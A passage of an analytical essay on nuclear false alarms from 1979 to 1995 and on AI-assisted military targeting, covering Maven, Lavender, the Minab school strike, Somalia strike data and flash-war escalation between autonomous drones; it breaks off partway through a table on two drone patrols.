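*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (US senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) puts the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. Satellites should detect the heat of its engine soon after launch, and radars should detect the missile several minutes later. A submarine can fire from much closer. The warning times below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

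| Sensor | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| American satellites, from the 1970s | 25–30 minutes |
| American long-range radars, early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| American radars watching for submarine missiles, 1960s | 3–7 minutes |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Perhaps 30 minutes |
| Soviet radars, 1983 | Up to 15 minutes |

Only part of this time is available for a decision:

decision time = flight time − time to detect − time to assess − time to carry out the order.

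Suppose detection takes two minutes, assessment takes six, and sending the order to the crews and launching the missiles takes ten. If the incoming missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, that leaves 12 minutes to reach the president, explain the warning and get an answer. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, the warheads would land before the crews could fire. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

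The time limit matters most under launch on warning, the policy of firing one's own missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before warheads land. Its supporters fear that a country that waits could lose its land-based missiles and the command centres that control them. But nobody can recall a nuclear missile, so a launch in response to a false alarm would start a real war. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack.

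American warning officers regularly dealt with ambiguous signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conference calls about missile displays between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior officers. Nobody had ever convened the final level, a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president.

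One of those four events began on October 3, 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket about to fall from orbit for a submarine missile. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

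### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to records at the National Security Archive. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, had been testing new software with a simulated world war, and the test data had entered the live system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack, which made it harder to dismiss than earlier false warnings.

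In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm for the president. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

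Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Brown said that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives a more alarming account, in which missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had reason to reassure the president.

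Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, tells a well-known story in his memoirs that Brzezinski was one minute from phoning Carter when Odom told him the alarm was false. Gates heard the story second-hand, and Brown's detailed explanation includes no such call.

Investigators never established exactly what went wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money.

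Brown assured Carter that new rules had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records. In one case an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, partly because they knew tests were under way. The military then built a separate test centre.

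### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of those zeros with twos at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose screen was clear. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD staff could not see the false reports they were sending because their screen received its data by a different route. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their planes and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already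 landed.

Officers had good reasons to disbelieve the warning. The sensors again showed nothing, each command post received different numbers, and the numbers did not fit any sensible plan of attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes.

Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident. The conference set off further steps under standing procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already reported no threat.

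Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The error returned, a program meant to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs both nights from declassified records. It finds the second alert hard to justify, because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. SAC stood down 13 minutes after the conference ended.

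NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to others. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

### Five missiles over Montana, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command of the warning bunker, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the system's programs, and reports that the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

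Petrov judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellites gave about 30 minutes of warning and the radars 15, so waiting for the radars could have used up half the warning time.

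Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana, because of how the sun, the base and the satellite had lined up. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. The five reports had a single cause, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence. The next year the Soviet Union began using another satellite that viewed the same bases from a different angle.

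The false alarm Petrov received was probably less dangerous than popular accounts suggest when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, also writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. But several higher levels of command would have reviewed the alarm, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. On a warning alone, leaders would most likely have gone no further than a preliminary order to ready the forces. The exact launch arrangements at the time remain unclear, however, and Petrov could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm.

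### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to a history by EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. Russian radar crews could not immediately identify it. Russia had received notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

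McKevitt (2026), in *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*, writes that the Russians mistook a rocket for a nuclear missile heading for Moscow. An aide brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. But the rocket was flying towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, and Russian satellites showed no wider attack, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) notes.

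Some accounts rank this among the times the world came closest to nuclear war, but Russian officers described it as much less serious. One of them told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket's path had not required any extraordinary action. The same 1997 article, quoted by Russia Matters, suggests that missile-defence officers used the episode to show Yeltsin how important they were and delay a reorganisation. The evidence for a near-launch is therefore weak. If a notice had reached the right radar station, it would have prevented the alarm without any change to the warning computers.

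### Did the safeguards work?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear forces. He argues that redundancy, such as backup equipment and extra checks, can itself cause accidents, because each addition can fail or interact with the rest in ways nobody planned for. The American alarms support his argument, since the November 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning system and the June 1980 alarms came from a message used to check the communication lines.

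Sagan also thinks a false alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In his view, officials blamed a chip or a misplaced tape and avoided harder questions about how they had designed the system.

Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. But GAO, Congress's auditor, said in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Brown seems to have been torn. In one memo he called the computer problem "very serious", but six days later he suggested telling the press that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data.

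Distinguishing reversible precautions from irreversible ones makes these interpretations easier to reconcile. Suppose each of two independent warning channels gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000 and misses one attack in 100.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either channel reports an attack | About 2 hours in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Act only if both do | 1 hour in 100 million | About 2 in 100 |

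In June 1980, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines under something like the looser rule, which requires less agreement among sensors. This was reasonable because it could reverse the step in minutes. A launch would have required far more agreement and the president's authorization. Adding sensors can therefore cause more minor alarms while making a mistaken launch less likely. As with spare servers, the benefit depends on the channels failing independently.

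Reversible steps also carry some risk, because the other side may see them. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to signs of an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

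The absence of a launch is only weak evidence of how likely one was. If each of the four alarms had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a launch, all four would end without one 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent if the chance was one in ten. Someone who had thought these two chances equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about three to two.

The records show that, in the American cases, officers had evidence contradicting the alarm within minutes, but they can't show what the same officers would have done in the middle of a war. The United States is still declassifying its files. Parts of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on the chip problem, stayed secret until January 2025. Far fewer Soviet records are available.

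### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. They responded with Perimeter, a system for launching missiles even if the leadership was dead. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

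Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts that Horowitz draws on, the system first tried to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired the rockets itself. A machine could therefore have sent the launch order, unless the rockets waited for the officers in the bunker, in which case Perimeter only moved the decision to people of lower rank. Only Russian records could show whether the rockets waited.

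Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely, because leaders who were sure that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait for proof of an attack. But the system also left launch orders to very few people and relied heavily on automation, which made Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, uneasy when he learned of it.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

Horowitz argues that AI could make false alarms either more or less dangerous. Software that recognised launches sooner would give leaders more time to think. If it cut detection and assessment from eight minutes to four, the president in the earlier example would have 16 minutes instead of 12. But this helps only if people use the time to look for mistakes. A military that was too confident in its software might reduce the number of watch officers, or train them so little that they accepted whatever the software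 reported. The software would also have been trained on simulated attacks, because there are no real large-scale attacks to learn from.

Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles, and American officers doubted the random twos, because the errors looked implausible. The 1979 simulation looked real, and officers identified the error by checking the sensors directly. A trained model could make mistakes as convincing as that simulation. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that phoning NORAD might not resolve the doubt if nobody there knew how the software had reached its assessment.

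According to Horowitz, a state's willingness to take such risks depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike). A confident state has the least reason to hand decisions to unreliable software. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose forces are more vulnerable, might be more tempted. He thinks Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, fits this pattern because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's.

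AI could also undermine that confidence if it helped an enemy track missile submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. The sensors needed to track submarines would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

He acknowledges that researchers "lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of what AI will do to nuclear stability. His argument about motives is plausible, but American history complicates it. In the late 1970s, the United States included launching under attack in its war plans even though it had missile submarines at sea. Confidence in the ability to retaliate may make automation less tempting without removing the pressure to decide quickly.

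### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a statement of principles the same year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

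In the spring of 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still listed all four countries as having said they would keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on the list. These promises are political statements, so a later government could drop them without breaking a treaty.

The American wording is more demanding because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision itself. A state could keep the final decision with a person while letting software produce the only assessment that person sees. Even the American promise does not specify how much time or independent evidence the human must have. In June 1980, humans were involved at every step and recognised the false alarm within minutes, but they took half an hour to end it.

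## Does machine-assisted targeting multiply mistakes?

An officer on nuclear watch judges one alarm at a time, but officers in a large air campaign may have to approve hundreds of targets a day. Decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks options for people to approve, now help select many of those targets. These systems fire nothing themselves, so there is formally a human in the loop for every strike. But if they propose targets faster than people can check them, more mistakes may get through. This is hard to test against real wars because militaries seldom disclose which strikes involved AI.

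### From a stored record to a strike

The US military relies on Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

A proposed target may start as a stored record of a site and its use. The official American target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Other information comes from sensors, and Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.

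*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers use the targeting software Maven. An officer can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. From late 2024, Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help produce these lists. When the officer picks a target, the software suggests which unit should attack it, with which weapon and from which direction. After the attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

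People can catch a mistake at several points. Analysts are supposed to keep the records up to date. They can also vet a target by checking the intelligence behind it, but American doctrine makes this optional. A commander must then decide whether the target is military and whether to attack it. These checks back each other up only if they draw on different information. If the analyst and the commander both rely on the same outdated record, the second check adds little, as with the Patriot crew's IFF check in 2003.

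### More targets, less time for each

The number of wrong strikes is roughly

wrong strikes ≈ proposed targets × share that are wrong × share of those that reviewers miss.

If the last two factors stay constant, ten times as many targets means ten times as many wrong strikes. But the last factor will probably change if the number of reviewers stays the same. In the example below, 20 analysts each work ten hours a day, and two percent of the proposals are wrong.

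| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 2 | 20 |
| Review time per target | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Share of mistakes that analysts miss | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Wrong strikes | 0.4 | 12 |

In this example, ten times the output leads to 30 times as many wrong strikes. The miss rates are invented, and a real team might do better or worse with 12 minutes. At these rates, to make up for the faster pace and keep wrong strikes at 0.4 a day, the software could get only one proposal in 1,500 wrong, instead of one in 50.

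Faster targeting software can add to the number of wrong strikes because it leaves people less time to learn from the first mistakes. According to White House figures that Klare cites, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If investigators need a week to trace a wrong strike to a fault in the records, forces attacking at that rate will hit about 2,400 more targets in the meantime. For fixed sites such as bases, the software may only bring wrong strikes forward, since the number of targets is limited and commanders might have attacked the same ones anyway.

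### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review is *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine. It reported that the Israeli army had used a program of the same name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight.

According to +972's sources, as summarised in Fortune (2024), the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people. The dataset also included some Palestinian civil defence workers, which could have led the program to mark others who resembled them.

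The sources said the army knew the program was wrong about ten percent of the time. If that means ten percent of the people it marked were not militants, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. The figure probably doesn't mean that Lavender wrongly marked ten percent of all civilians, because Gaza has more than two million people and the list would then have been several times longer.

In the extract in Longreads (2024), one source describes officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. This check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. Abraham also reports there that early in the war the army did not require officers to find out why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

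Checking 37,000 people for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. A team of thirty could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same five weeks. So if the account is accurate, the army could have reviewed the names more carefully, and the short checks reflected its priorities more than any technical limit. The officers reportedly said that most people on the list were too unimportant to deserve more time, which fits this interpretation.

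The Israeli military disputes this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military confirmed using AI to guide its intelligence officers but said that the output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Both sides could be describing the same procedure, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. They disagree about how much checking took place. +972's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would settle most of the disagreement.

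### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had announced it was closing because of the war, but the missiles struck within about half an hour, while many children were still waiting for their parents.

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April, the county prosecutor replaced an earlier Iranian total of 168 with 156, including 120 students. Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died. The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, which CNN cites as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Others quoted state media as giving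 168 for all the dead, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' count is the most reliable, because the group looked for independent confirmation of names that came from the government.

The school once shared a compound with a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the two together, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were visible by 2018.

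An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Repeated reviews can make an old record look well supported even if every reviewer has relied on the same information.

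The military's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings about potential targets in Iran and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

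If CNN's account is right, it shows how one human decision can have the same effect as a fault in many copies of a program. Each stale record was a separate problem that someone might have caught by following the warning, but a decision to bypass the warnings removed that protection from every target it covered. We don't know how many other records were wrong. The strike on the school at Minab killed more than 150 people. If it was the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate was 0.1 percent. Even at that rate, 13,000 strikes would include 13 mistakes.

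### A target every 86 seconds

The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. People may have had much longer than that to check each one, because officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets over 60 eight-hour days, for example, could have spent almost five hours on each.

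But the military also reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists in the last weeks before the war, so staff may have had less time to review those. The average doesn't show which targets received a long review and which received none. That may not matter much for the school, because it was a fixed building and staff had years to correct the record. A Patriot crew has about a minute because a missile is coming, whereas the commanders in this case largely set their own deadline. They had a military reason to strike many sites at once, before Iran could respond, but that was a reason to begin the checks earlier.

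### Software, stale records or haste?

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that military investigators had found the United States responsible for the strike, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blamed people. It points out that reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military, and would have had to compare current satellite photos with older ones to find the mistake.

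Accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation in September gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investigators found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The title is stronger than these findings. According to 凤凰网's summary, some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

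These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The stale record explains why the building looked like a target, and the military had stale records long before Claude existed. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But the record led to harm only because somebody put the site on a strike list and didn't check it. Either staffing cuts or haste could explain the missing check.

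The evidence that software helped to select the school is weaker. Klare writes that the site had ended up on an AI-generated list, according to a preliminary assessment, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The report about Central Command's expectations suggests that Maven could have contributed without proposing the school, if people thought it was doing a check that it was not doing. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, since the staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning from the software instead of on its advice.

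This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the commanders saw warnings and bypassed them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one system while staff expected them in another, or some people bypassed them and others never saw them. The unpublished report may explain which. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, held the command responsible, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

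### How long the mistake took to correct

The military learned fairly quickly what had gone wrong. Analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week. But Cohen writes that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the available intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigators interviewed people involved in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a few officers to see the results.

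An investigation that identifies the faulty database does little to speed up the correction if the officers choosing later targets can't read the findings. Commanders may have warned their staff in other ways, and the number of later errors from the same cause is unknown.

Replacing the old database would help, but its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and to send anything odd to a person. The Pentagon has announced an initiative to use more AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also decided to make Maven a permanent program across the military.

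### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes mistakes more common, so Airwars looked at a longer period. It has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. In a study published in November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision arrived there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny gives these figures, apart from the last row, which follows from them:

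| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

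The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is far too large to be explained by chance.

But other things changed besides Maven. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special forces in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets changed dramatically. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes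 could have increased the number of strikes, the risk of each one, or both.

The causes are even harder to separate because the looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under those rules. A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, but the Pentagon rarely says which did. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes involved AI. Unless the military starts recording this, its own analysts can't make the comparison either.

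Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is fair, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm. They do count against the simple argument for targeting software, that better technology reduces civilian deaths whatever else changes. If Maven made each strike more accurate, the improvement was too small to offset the other changes.

### A vehicle that people had missed

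One case shows more directly how software can lead to a strike that would not otherwise have happened. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

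A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was in it, which computer vision could not have determined. Accuracy figures for object detection therefore leave out an important source of error. A system that finds every vehicle in a valley will give commanders many more decisions to make about strangers, and if they get the same share of those decisions wrong, better detection will lead to more wrong strikes.

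Maven's detection was often poor as well. According to Pentagon data in Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The data date from 2024 or earlier, so current versions may do better. The figures also don't distinguish between overlooking a camouflaged tank, which loses a military an opportunity, and mistaking a bus for a tank, which can kill the passengers.

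### A ship's cargo and drones that chose their own targets

A single wrong report can also lead to a confrontation, as a false, AI-assisted report of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship nearly did in 2026. Scale played no part in that case, but time did, because a boarding takes long enough to prepare that someone could still find the error. A missile strike based on the same report might have been over before anyone did. Because the report described the cargo and did not just recommend an action, everyone who later reviewed the plan may have been weighing the right response to a danger that did not exist.

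When a weapon selects its own targets, nobody has the chance to catch a mistaken choice before it strikes. In 2026, Russian drones reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia while choosing targets themselves. If so, they were autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems, and the last human check was the decision to launch them. Responsibility is harder to trace in such a case because the software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or the people who launched the drones may have sent them where they were likely to encounter civilians and accepted the result. Witnesses could not tell which had happened, so investigators would need the drones' software or the operators' instructions.

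Far fewer people died in Zaporizhzhia than in Minab, where humans approved the strike, so human approval does not by itself limit the harm from a wrong target.

### Could the same software prevent mistakes?

Supporters of targeting software argue that it lets people consider more information before they attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war with Iran that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

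The argument that software can reduce mistakes has some force. People without such software also misidentify targets, and a tired analyst can't compare thousands of buildings with last month's satellite images. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, suggests using object recognition to watch the area around a target and send an alert if more people appear. In Minab, software that compared old and new images could have detected the fence, the separate entrance or the football pitch.

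But these are proposals, and there is little evidence from the field. Cooper's statement was about speed and gave no figures for civilian harm. The Somalia data show no improvement, although they are too confounded to rule one out. The strongest support for them is still the example of Minab, where the mistake was of a kind that looks easy for a machine to catch.

Suppose such a check were run on the 1,000 daily targets from the earlier example, and ten of them were buildings that had changed use. A program compares each record with current images and public maps. It catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags five percent of the valid targets, or about 50. The same 20 analysts would then have 59 doubtful cases and could spend more than three hours on each, instead of 12 minutes on every target. One wrong target would still get through unless someone caught it another way.

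False alarms reduce the time analysts have for each case. A simpler program that flagged every record more than five years old might mark half the list, leaving them 24 minutes per case. Commanders in a hurry would be tempted to ignore the flags, as they reportedly did with the warnings about Iran. A flag based on visible changes to the building is more useful than one based on the record's age, because it gives the analyst something specific to look at. But a commander could bypass that flag too, unless the software kept the target off the strike list until somebody had checked it.

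## Could automated forces start or widen a war by reacting to each other?

Targeting software such as Maven passes its output to officers on its own side. If two rival forces both let machines respond without approval, each side's moves become the other side's input, as happened with the two booksellers' pricing programs. Some researchers fear that this could lead to a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it. Their argument has four premises:

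1. Rivals let machines carry out some military responses, because a side that waits for a person may lose.
2. Each side's machines respond to what the other side's machines do.
3. Nobody has tested how the two sides' machines behave together, because each side hides its systems from the other.
4. The exchange can grow before leaders understand it and stop it.

If all four hold, a false alarm or a minor clash could start a war that neither government chose, or widen one already under way.

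Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. The software would have to respond to signs of attack in a split second, because drones that waited might not survive to fire. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. They argued that militaries could not test or rehearse such encounters.

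Scharre, in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), put more weight on the competition for speed and the lack of circuit breakers in battle. Horowitz made a related argument in "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to GovAI's introduction to his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focuses on how autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people less control over battlefield choices. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the worry to whole national defence systems, where one error could set off a spiral of attacks and counterattacks.

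These premises make a flash war possible, but not necessarily likely. An exchange grows only if the two sides' response factors multiply to more than one. Two forces that each fired one shot for every two they received would soon stop. For a war to follow, the fighting must also spread from machines to targets that governments would go to war over.

### Two drone patrols at a disputed border

Suppose countries A and B each keep 20 armed drones on patrol over a disputed border, a few kilometres apart. Each side's software treats an apparent missile launch as an attack and fires one missile back. After that, it fires two missiles for each drone it loses. A missile takes ten seconds to arrive, and each one destroys a different drone.

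| Time | What happens | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Commanders choose the rules for returning fire | Require approval, or keep the patrols farther apart |
| 0 seconds | One of A's drones takes a glint of sunlight for a launch and fires | Refuse, but only if the drone has to ask |
| 0–10 seconds | A's missile flies towards B's drone | Abort it, if the missile allows this and someone has noticed |
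| 10–50 seconds | B fires two missiles, A four, B eight and A fifteen | Order one side's drones to stop |
| Next few minutes | A has lost 10 drones and B all 20 | Find out what happened and call the other government |
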